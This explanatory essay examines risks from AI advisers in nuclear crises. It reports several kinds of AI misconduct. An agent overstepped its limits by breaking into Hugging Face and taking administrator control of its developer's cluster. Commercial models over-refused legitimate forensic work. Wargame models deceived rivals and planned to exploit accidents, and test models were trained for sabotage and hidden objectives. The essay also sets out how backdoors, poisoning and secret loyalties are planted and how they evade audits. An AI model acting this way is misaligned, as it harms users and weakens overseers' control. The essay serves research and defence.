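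BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano lists manipulation campaigns among the things more powerful AI could carry out. An AI that wanted power might use a nuclear crisis to weaken the governments that could stop it, but it might equally want to prevent a war that would destroy the data centres and power stations it runs on. Christiano's argument about takeover makes it more plausible that a model would manipulate people, but doesn't show that it would push them towards nuclear war.

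In 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with a long history in nuclear strategy, studied whether AI could cause human extinction using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive.

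The team thought an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without humans. Vermeer finds pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than "AI doom".

The RAND study is reassuring about extinction but much less so about nuclear advice, since a war could kill hundreds of millions of people without causing extinction. An AI adviser that misled a president into ordering a strike would not need to control any missiles, because the president already does. It also wouldn't need to survive without humans, unless survival was part of its aim. Of the study's four requirements, it would need only a harmful aim and the ability to persuade and conceal.

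Others think ordinary error and hostile states are much larger dangers than misaligned AI. Dumbacher's case for keeping AI out of early warning, for example, does not depend on AI systems having aims of their own. The historical record supports this view, and the known cases of AI models misleading their users mostly involve unfinished tasks and invented citations.

Anthropic's assessment lies between these positions. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low" until August 2026, when it raised the rating to "low" after incidents during cybersecurity tests made it less certain. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz tentatively agreed that "low" was still right for the models released in November.

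Much of the disagreement is about how well the past predicts future risk. Those who emphasise error and hostile states extrapolate from decades in which no leader had a capable AI adviser, while Christiano extrapolates from a few years of rapid improvement in models that already cheat to get high scores. If a crisis began tomorrow, bad advice would more likely come from an honest mistake or a forgery than from a misaligned AI, because AI advisers still have little direct part in nuclear decisions and their known deceptions are mostly small. That could change within a few years if leaders rely on stronger models for longer and less supervised work.

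The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it appears. If an adviser deliberately left out an important report, investigators would probably record it as an oversight unless someone had kept the adviser's reasoning and a full list of what it had read.

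## An adviser altered by a hostile state, and the search for a hidden motive

An AI adviser may leave out an important report because a foreign government trained it to. Removing a forgery from its inputs would not fix such an adviser. A rival that wanted an American president to hesitate in one particular crisis could alter the adviser so that it gave good advice for years and then understated the rival's preparations when that crisis came.

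There is no public record of a state altering another government's AI adviser, but this is only mildly reassuring. Dave Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, points out that victims are reluctant to publicise such a compromise and attackers have no reason to.

### How someone could alter a model

An attacker can publish text on the open web and hope that a developer collects it for the first and largest stage of training. The attacker can't control whether the text survives the developer's filters or has the intended effect. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives an example from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The text entered the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules. An attacker with an insider at the company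 could instead add examples to the smaller, mostly private datasets that shape how the finished model behaves. An attacker could also train an altered copy elsewhere and swap it for the real one.

The tampering might give the model a general slant, such as sympathy for the Chinese Communist Party, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. It might instead add a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a particular phrase. Or it might create what Banerjee and Aarne call a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which the model looks for ways to serve the attacker in any situation. They consider this the most serious long-term threat, but judged that the models of the time were not capable enough to scheme for anyone. Models have improved a lot since, so that judgment may be out of date.

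A simple backdoor can be planted in a language model with very little text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this on 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The planted documents were designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

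Filters force an attacker to plant more documents, but perhaps not enough to stop a state. If a filter catches a share *c* of the planted documents and 250 must get through, the attacker has to plant 250/(1 − *c*). A filter that catches 99.9% therefore raises the number to 250,000. That is a lot for one person, but a state that already runs propaganda sites could probably manage it.

Gibberish is very different from slanted nuclear advice, however, and a president's staff would notice it at once. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small and medium-sized versions of the Chinese model Qwen to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would help one politician. The models did so only when the user already held extreme views of that kind. One version learned a fixed reply to a fixed phrase after 896 examples, whereas the loyalty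 took about 60,000 conversations and still appeared in only about 70% of the situations meant to provoke it. A state that wanted subtly slanted advice at the right moment would therefore probably need an insider, or far more than 250 web pages.

### From "Sleeper Agents" to backdoor scanners

Developers can't rely on ordinary safety training to remove a backdoor. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published "Sleeper Agents", which showed that a model could behave helpfully in tests and harmfully once the context changed. The change could be as simple as a different year in the model's instructions, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains. The harmful behaviour survived safety training, and training the model against attempts to provoke that behaviour could hide it rather than remove it.

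Later results are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes using probes, which are simple statistical tests on a model's internal activity, to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The probes scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%, and some worked without any information about the trigger. Specialised training also removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training. A Microsoft scanner, which also needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

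The scanner works mainly on fixed triggers and was tested on models with at most 14 billion parameters. In a nuclear adviser, the trigger might be a situation rather than a phrase, such as any crisis over Taiwan in which the president is considering an alert.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors to test what an auditor could find without the training data or a clean copy for comparison. The auditor knew which behaviour to look for but not what triggered it. The best method tried about 24,000 candidate words and word fragments and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, and the method cannot find one that is missing from it.

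Some of the *ToxScreen* models had no trigger word and wrote negatively about a famous person whenever that person came up. An adviser altered in the same way might consistently portray one allied leader as unreliable, and readers could easily mistake this for analysis.

An auditor may also find signs of a backdoor without being able to trigger it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a rebuilt sleeper agent and found phrases such as "you are now deployed". These were close to the real trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, but none of them set off the backdoor. If an audit of a nuclear adviser ended this way, officials would have to decide whether to withdraw it without having seen it do anything wrong.

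### The hidden-objective game of March 2025

A model with a hidden motive may have no trigger to find. In Anthropic's "Auditing language models for hidden objectives" (March 2025), researchers planted such a motive in a model, trained the model to conceal it, and asked four teams to work out what it was.

The planted motive was to exploit errors in the reward model, which scores answers during training. The AI was meant to do whatever the reward model wrongly scored highly, whether or not users wanted it. Researchers can plant a motive like this by training a model on invented documents that describe it as fact. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a similar technique. It includes a sample document in which people share AI-written recipes with chocolate where it doesn't belong, after a fictional Oxford study of such errors.

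Three of the four teams found the motive. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, auditors succeeded only if they had the model's weights and training data. The team that could only question the model failed. Asking the model directly about its aims did not work under realistic conditions. Tools that break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts could recover the motive. The researchers also had the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer, because that message may contain information the model has learned to leave out of its answers.

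Only one team had limited access, so its failure might have been due to the team rather than the access. Still, most outside auditors have the same limited access, as would a defence ministry that rented a commercial model without its weights or training data. The ministry would need to negotiate for both before renting the model, since it could hardly do so during a crisis.

### What newer audits found and missed

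By July 2025 Anthropic had automated some of this work. Its paper *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that an AI agent found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a blind test of five versions of Claude. The researchers had trained three to sabotage Anthropic's work and left two harmless. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results and sorted all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur.

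The agent alone would have caught only one of the three. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but that evidence was lost when the software averaged scores over thousands of conversations, many with unrelated odd behaviour. The human found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores. This matters for a nuclear adviser, which might do serious harm in one conversation out of thousands and still have an excellent average.

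Two hours is fast, but the saboteurs were easy targets because the researchers had not trained them to hide. One wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, then considered that refusing a suspicious request might earn it trust if the request was a test. A state's engineers would presumably try to remove such admissions.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and trained them not to confess. One of the behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool. The average was 22.2% on the models that were hardest to audit. These figures are generous because the investigator could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of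 them was right, whereas a president could do little with a list of ten possible motives for an adviser.

Tools that examined the models' internals helped less than tools that generated a wide range of questions. This seems to conflict with the March 2025 result, but here the AI investigator lacked the training data and often misread the internal tools' output. One tool, meant to make models more honest, led them to admit to faults they didn't have. Investigators should therefore treat a confession as a lead to check, particularly if it names a foreign government. The investigator in *AuditBench* was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model would probably do better, although the models being audited have improved too.

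The most worrying result comes from Lamerton and Roger's models with a loyalty to a politician. Auditors who did not know whom the loyalty served detected it 0% of the time using five standard ways of questioning the models, even when they knew what kind of user would activate it. Once they knew the politician's name, the highest success rate for any method on any model was 17%.

Audits of commercial models have gaps too. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough. METR noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. A clean audit is therefore decent evidence against open sabotage, but it does little to rule out a narrow loyalty that someone has carefully hidden.

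### Planted or accidental?

Even a successful audit may identify an adviser's aim without showing where it came from. Suppose auditors find that an adviser plays down Russian military preparations. A Russian agent may have poisoned its training data, the model may have picked up the slant from Russian propaganda that the developer collected with the rest of the web, or training may have rewarded reassuring answers. The audit findings could be the same in all three cases.

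In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports xAI's explanation that nobody intended this, and that it came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. That is plausible, but an outsider who saw only the behaviour could reasonably have suspected a planted loyalty. xAI could at least examine its own training. A government that suspected a foreign state of altering its adviser would have to rely on the developer, which would have an interest in the answer because an accident and a break-in may embarrass it in different ways.

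The obvious clue is whom the adviser's aim benefits, which investigators can test by swapping names. They can give the adviser the same crisis with Russia, China, India or an invented country as the rival, and check whether its advice favours one of them. Lamerton and Roger did this with politicians, and told the auditors everything about the loyalty. One model showed loyal behaviour towards the politician it was loyal to in 18% of answers, and towards each of four others in 4–8%.

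A swap test also needs an unaltered copy of the model for comparison. In a related test, Lamerton and Roger's smallest altered model appeared loyal in 40% of conversations, but the unaltered version did so in 70%. An auditor without that comparison could easily have reported a loyalty that nobody had planted. A full search covering 20 states and 50 crisis situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would require 20,000 conversations. A government could probably afford that for one nuclear adviser, but it might not think of the right 50 situations.

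If an adviser's unwanted aim benefits a rival state, that alone is weaker evidence that someone planted the aim than it seems. In an invented example, suppose someone planted 5% of the unwanted aims found in advisers, and 90% of those favour the rival. Suppose 20% of accidental aims favour it too, because a general reluctance to use force helps any rival. Learning that an aim favours the rival then raises the chance that someone planted it from 5% to only about 19%. If the adviser favours that rival and no other state, and only 2% of accidental aims are so specific, the chance rises to about 70%.

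That would still not prove the rival did it. A third state could plant a loyalty to the rival to start a quarrel, and a disgruntled employee could do so for private reasons. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers but also list misaligned AI as a possible one. A model that helps to train its successor might pass on its own aim, and investigators would then find signs of tampering even though no foreign state was involved.

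### What training records could prove

Records are better evidence of origin than the model's behaviour is. The easiest check is to compare the cryptographic hash of the model in use with that of the model the developer approved. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the model's weights changes it. If the hashes differ, someone has altered or replaced the model after approval, and access logs may show who. Matching hashes don't rule out an alteration during training.

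To trace a hidden aim to its source, investigators need the model's history. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to save snapshots throughout training, record where each piece of data came from and how they processed it, and keep the records in storage that nobody can rewrite. Investigators could then test successive snapshots to find when the aim first appeared and examine the data the model had just seen. If the aim appeared after a batch from one contractor, they could question that contractor. If the data came from another AI model, they would also have to investigate that model, because a model trained on another's output can pick up its traits from text that seems unrelated to them, though only if the two share the same base model.

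Searching the training data can reveal poisoning. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate each conversation in samples of 100 for signs of trouble. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 3.125%, one of the three with the highest rating was, which would still be enough to start an investigation. But Hughes and colleagues warn that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned data before anyone looks.

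Data can also be poisoned without looking suspicious. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another kind of attack, the model infers both the trigger and the harmful behaviour from individually harmless examples, without either appearing in the data.

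Investigators can therefore use records to prove that someone planted an aim much more easily than to prove that nobody did. A planted document, an unauthorised login or a mismatched hash is evidence of tampering, but a clean record may mean either that training produced the aim by accident or that the attacker hid the tampering well. Complete records are also impractical at present, since saving the full state of a large model at every step would take enormous storage, and developers often can't check a training run by repeating it exactly.

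### Why the origin matters to diplomats

Staff should first withdraw the adviser and recheck the advice it has already given, which they can do without knowing who is responsible. The choice of replacement depends more on the cause, because an earlier version from the same developer may share the poisoned data. That risk is one reason to buy from several developers.

A government's message to its rival depends almost entirely on how its AI adviser acquired the hidden aim. If training produced the aim by accident, the rival's own advisers may have a similar fault, especially if both countries' developers use similar methods. Telling the rival could make both sides safer, and the planned AI incident channel between Washington and Beijing would be a natural way to do so.

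If the rival planted the aim, it would learn from the same message that its operation had failed, and perhaps how the government found out. The government would also have to ask why the rival wanted influence over nuclear advice, and whether it had altered other systems. The government might expel diplomats, retaliate against the rival's networks or raise its alert level in case an attack was coming. Banerjee and Aarne note that fear of being caught discourages states from such operations, because exposure causes diplomatic damage and risks retaliation. That fear weakens if governments can never establish who was responsible.

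Falsely accusing a rival of sabotaging nuclear advice during a crisis could be worse than saying nothing, because the rival might conclude that the accuser was inventing a pretext for war. A guilty rival would deny the accusation in much the same words as an innocent one, so a denial would not help leaders tell which they faced. A careful investigation could take weeks or months, but leaders might have to deal with the rival that same day. They could truthfully say that they had withdrawn a faulty adviser and did not yet know the cause, which would explain any sudden change in their behaviour without accusing anyone.

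## The King's College nuclear games: deception mistaken for incompetence

When a government keeps quiet about a fault, its rival has to guess whether a sudden change in the government's behaviour was deliberate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) recorded AI models making such guesses about one another in simulated nuclear crises. The models mistook apparent deception for incompetence and accidents for aggression.

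### How the games worked

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the crisis and its rival's honesty and forecast the rival's next move. It then signalled an intended action and chose an actual one, which didn't have to match the signal. Both players moved at the same time. Afterwards each could see what the other had signalled and done over the last five turns.

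The 30 options ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's cities. Payne gave each option a number that the models did not see, such as 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for full nuclear war. The player that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

### What the models announced and what they did

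| Moves | Action matched signal | Action below signal | Action above signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, all | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Gemini, all | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| Claude, all | 72% | 11% | 18% |
| Claude, low level (under 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Claude, middle level (200–500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Claude, high level (over 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Overall, Claude and GPT-5.2 were about equally reliable, but Claude more often did more than it had announced and GPT-5.2 more often did less. Payne thinks Claude was following a strategy of building trust while the stakes were low, then going beyond its signals once nuclear weapons were involved. In one game, Claude signalled that it would move nuclear weapons forward, then threatened its rival's cities. Rivals still rated Claude's signals "highly credible" about half the time, even though they could see the mismatches.

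The pattern is probably less neat than the percentages make it look. Payne counted a signal and an action as matching if they were within 50 points of each other, and every conventional option lies between 3 and 100. A player could announce broad sanctions (30), begin ground advances (70) and still count as honest. Among the nuclear options, a difference of one step usually counted as a mismatch. Payne also seems to have sorted Claude's moves by action rather than by signal. That makes overshooting look more common at high levels, because a player that takes an extreme action could have announced few options above it.

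The evidence of intent is thin too. To show that Claude knew what it was doing, Payne quotes it explaining why it had escalated above the move it expected from its rival, but the quote doesn't explain why it had announced something milder. One part of the rules states that players saw each other's signals only after both had moved, though another part implies that they saw them earlier. If they saw them afterwards, a false signal could affect a player's reputation but couldn't set up a surprise on the same turn.

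### A strategy taken for a fault

On turn 7 of one game, GPT-5.2 considered why Claude kept escalating further than it had announced. It blamed "poor self-calibration," meaning that Claude either couldn't anticipate how others would interpret its choices or couldn't control its own escalation. GPT-5.2 lost decisively. Payne calls this explanation projection, because GPT-5.2 valued consistency and did not allow for a rival that might exceed its signals on purpose.

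GPT-5.2's diagnosis may have been partly right, because the simulation included random accidents that made a player's action more escalatory than the one it chose. Payne records that Claude had one such accident by turn 5 of a game against GPT-5.2, which may have been the same game. The counts of mismatches between signals and actions also seem to include accidents. Claude's actions exceeded its signals about 34 times in roughly 190 moves, and the tournament had 46 accidents across all players. If a third of those accidents were Claude's, they could account for up to 15 of its 34 mismatches.

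Staff could make GPT-5.2's mistake with an AI adviser. If the adviser keeps understating a threat, "poorly calibrated" is a comfortable explanation because it calls for an adjustment rather than an investigation. Staff should test that explanation by sorting the adviser's errors by how much was at stake and whom they helped. Deliberate errors should occur mainly where they benefit the deceiver, whereas poor calibration should also cause errors on unimportant questions.

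Another assessment that Payne quotes gave the possible explanations as "either deliberate deception or poor impulse control" and settled on deception. Assuming deception is safer against a deceiver but dangerous if the rival has just had an accident.

### Accidents taken for aggression

Payne added accidents to represent miscommunication, unauthorised action and technical failure. Whenever a player chose an option at 125 or above, where nuclear signalling begins, the simulation had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of raising the action by one to three steps. The chance depended on how high the player had judged the risk of miscalculation. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games.

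The rival saw only the escalated action. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote of Claude's "consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the common human error of explaining others' actions by their character and overlooking their circumstances.

The simulation privately told the affected player that its escalation was an accident, which contradicts Payne's statement that neither side could distinguish intended escalation from unintended. It also prompted the player to consider telling its rival, but no player ever did. Some planned to exploit the misunderstanding instead. Claude reasoned that an accident might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing, and Gemini reasoned that looking like a "madman" might work to its advantage.

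An admission might not have worked, since a player that had escalated on purpose could offer the same excuse. Whether a rival should believe the excuse depends on the player's record. Suppose accidents affect 10% of a player's nuclear-level moves. If the player deliberately exceeds its signals in only 5% of such moves, about two-thirds of its overshoots are accidents. If it does so in 50%, only about one in eleven is an accident. A government that usually does what it announces therefore has a much better chance of being believed when it says an escalation was accidental.

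The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that accidents in the games could only escalate, and that Payne's totals for the models' behaviour include them. Accidents caused two of the tournament's three full nuclear wars, and Gemini chose the third deliberately. In the two accidental wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other. Both games then ended, so neither side could explain or apologise.

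Payne acknowledges this but still presents one of those wars as a surprise that GPT-5.2 had prepared through 18 turns of restraint. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 signalled 725 and chose 725, but an accident raised the recorded action to 1,000. A reader who saw only the signal and the recorded action would have mistaken the accident for a betrayal, as the rivals in the games did.

### Why the games don't show misalignment

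The models deceived their rivals, not the people they served. Payne had assigned them to lead states in conflict, under rules that let them announce one thing and do another, and described one of the two leaders as "cunning", so misleading an enemy was part of the role. The games therefore show that models can deceive and misread each other, but not that they would act against their own users, as models did in Anthropic's blackmail experiments. Still, a model that can mislead a rival leader probably has much of the skill needed to mislead a president.

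GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline, and its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900. Near the end of one game, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's threats as bluffs because it relied on a record of restraint that no longer applied. Staff who test an adviser only without time pressure might similarly misjudge how it would behave with ten minutes left.

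Payne concedes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the study can't fully isolate their effect. One scenario with a deadline also told players that whoever struck first would probably survive. The study included only 21 games and used models that newer ones have since replaced, so its results are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it would.

### Did the models or the game cause the escalation?

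The study became famous for the nuclear escalation in its games rather than its findings on deception. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) also quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use. Fewer games may have included an actual strike, because Payne counts any action at 450 or above as tactical nuclear use, and two of the options above 450 are threats.

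In September 2026 two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suggested that the games' objectives might explain the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe three games in which AI players faced a border crisis between two nuclear powers. In the first, the players set their own goals and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found a way out of the crisis. In the third, that side also received an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

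League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have settled the matter. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so either the objectives or the menu might explain why the results diverged. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the objectives and the menu separately.

The rival explanation is that models learn escalation from their training text. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments' public statements also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing they would use them.

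Objectives can't be the whole explanation, because different models behaved very differently in the same scenario. In Payne's alliance crisis, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while the game between Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities. But instructions clearly matter. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) asked a small Mistral model to think about de-escalation before each move, which cut its average escalation score by 57%. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48%. They tested only one model, but if an instruction of fewer than 50 words can have that much effect, a careless or hostile one might do as much harm.

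Suppose staff tell an AI adviser to end a crisis on their country's terms and it recommends a nuclear strike. The adviser may be pursuing the aim they gave it, in which case this isn't misaligned manipulation. Investigators should rerun the question without that objective before they suspect the model's training or a foreign state.

### The same model as an adviser

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models as advisers rather than as leaders. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country the model advised. The models gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, they chose among not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

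Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers on escalation, and nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of them. GPT-5.2 recommended nuclear use in less than 0.01%, yet by Payne's count it crossed the threshold for nuclear use in 64% of its games in his study.

Part of the gap comes from comparing single answers with whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If a model recommended nuclear use in 2% of its answers, and the turns were independent, the chance of at least one such recommendation in 16 turns would be about 28%. At GPT-5.2's rate, the chance would be under 0.2%, so the length of the games can't explain the 64%. More likely explanations are the rival that kept escalating, the rewards for territory, the deadlines and, in a few cases, the accidents.

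The benchmark is closer to an adviser's work, but its low rates may be too reassuring, because a real adviser would answer many questions as a crisis got worse, not one multiple-choice question. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so the study can't show whether the models were more or less cautious than officials would be.

Its results on consistency are more useful for telling error from manipulation. The researchers asked every question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for just 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who saw an adviser switch from restraint to a nuclear threat within an hour might mistake this normal variation for tampering, so staff need to measure it before a crisis. Consistency didn't mean restraint, since Gemini 3.1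 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

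## Who did it? The RAND exercise and the Hugging Face intrusion

In Payne's games, AI models had to guess whether a rival's escalation was deliberate, and they often guessed badly. In 2025 the RAND Corporation gave people a similar problem, a simulated cyberattack that nobody could trace at first. In 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's servers, and the company took about a week to learn whose agent it was.

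### The attack with no known author

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency". In each run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise an American president in a crisis. They had two hours and did no preparation.

The RAND exercise began after a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Participants had to recommend a response without being told who was responsible. The game then jumped forward a week, and they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody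 knew their goals.

The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to respond forcefully to head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

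The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it in the same week. To lock down networks together, American officials would have to tell Chinese officials which systems the agents had infected, and a government that expects a war hides that information. Chinese officials who saw American ships heading for Taiwan would have little reason to be open in return. A compromise might be worse than either course, since even a partial mobilisation could end the cooperation and still be too small to deter anyone.

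Wrongly trusting China would be easier to undo than wrongly blaming it. If the United States asks China for help and China turns out to be guilty, the United States has lost time and revealed some of what it knows. If it mobilises against an innocent China, China may mobilise too, and each side then has real military preparations to fear, whatever caused the original attack. But the participants said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them favour more aggressive responses, which are harder to reverse.

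They also looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These measures would gain time, but in a nuclear crisis a rival that saw its opponent suddenly sealing off data centres and protecting its command systems might think an attack was coming. Warning the rival beforehand would help. Participants in all four runs said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI. They wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any such crisis.

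The participants asked for a reliable way to identify the origin or owner of an attacking AI agent, and for a way to tell whether its attack was an accident. They were right to ask for both, because an agent could come from a Chinese laboratory without anyone in China having ordered it to attack.

The exercise can't predict what a real administration would do. Analysts filled 33 of the 50 seats across the four runs, and one run had a single current or former official. RAND changed the scenario slightly between runs, and Smith and colleagues don't report how many participants suspected China. The designers had also chosen to emphasise loss of control over AI. They gave the players the answer after a week, whereas a real committee might hear three agencies disagree. Still, participants in every run wanted better attribution, including those in the run made up entirely of current and former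 officials.

### Hugging Face's week without a suspect

Hugging Face is an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The statements of Hugging Face and OpenAI give this sequence:

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9–13 | Detects an intruder and locks it out | Is testing how well its models can hack |
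| 16 | Discloses the intrusion, source unknown | |
| 17 | | Asks, as a customer, whether the intruder reached its data |
| 19 | | Gets an alert about its models' behaviour inside its own network, and sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | Replies that it has already cancelled two of the stolen credentials | Asks Hugging Face to cancel credentials its models had collected, and realises that its models were the intruder |
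| 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |

The dates for OpenAI come from its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts the customer enquiry a day earlier, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August.

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model had powered the agent. It considered two possibilities: a commercial model whose safety limits someone had bypassed, or a freely downloadable model without such limits. Both assumed an attacker who had chosen to use AI against Hugging Face. In fact, a developer's own test had gone wrong, which the disclosure did not list as a possibility. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and according to The Decoder it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were involved.

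Hugging Face did not need to know the culprit to defend itself. It closed the flaws used in the intrusion, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. These no-regret responses locked the agents out, but only OpenAI could switch them off, and it did not yet know that it should. From 13 to 19 July, OpenAI's agents targeted the company's own internal network and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

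Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and did in hours what it says would usually take days. A government investigating its own AI adviser could lose time in the same way if it had not tested its tools beforehand.

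### What settled the question

On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because its own investigators had found that the intruder had taken them. It also told OpenAI that its investigators had found the same outside account and the network name of an OpenAI server.

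The matching credentials would have been weak evidence alone, because some of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the public internet, where a second intruder could also have found them. The server name might have meant that OpenAI was another victim, or that someone wanted to frame it. The outside account is stronger evidence, because each company found it independently. Together the three pieces of evidence make a strong case, and OpenAI had little to gain by confessing to something it hadn't done.

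Hugging Face would probably have found out that the agents were OpenAI's without the company's help, but it might have taken weeks. It already had the server name and the account, and it had recovered some of the agents' logs from a machine they had used as a base. According to its forensic report, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. These appeared to be connected to ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI was running, and to a similar test. They would have been an odd target for a criminal, so an investigator could have asked who was running those tests, and the FBI could have sought OpenAI's records.

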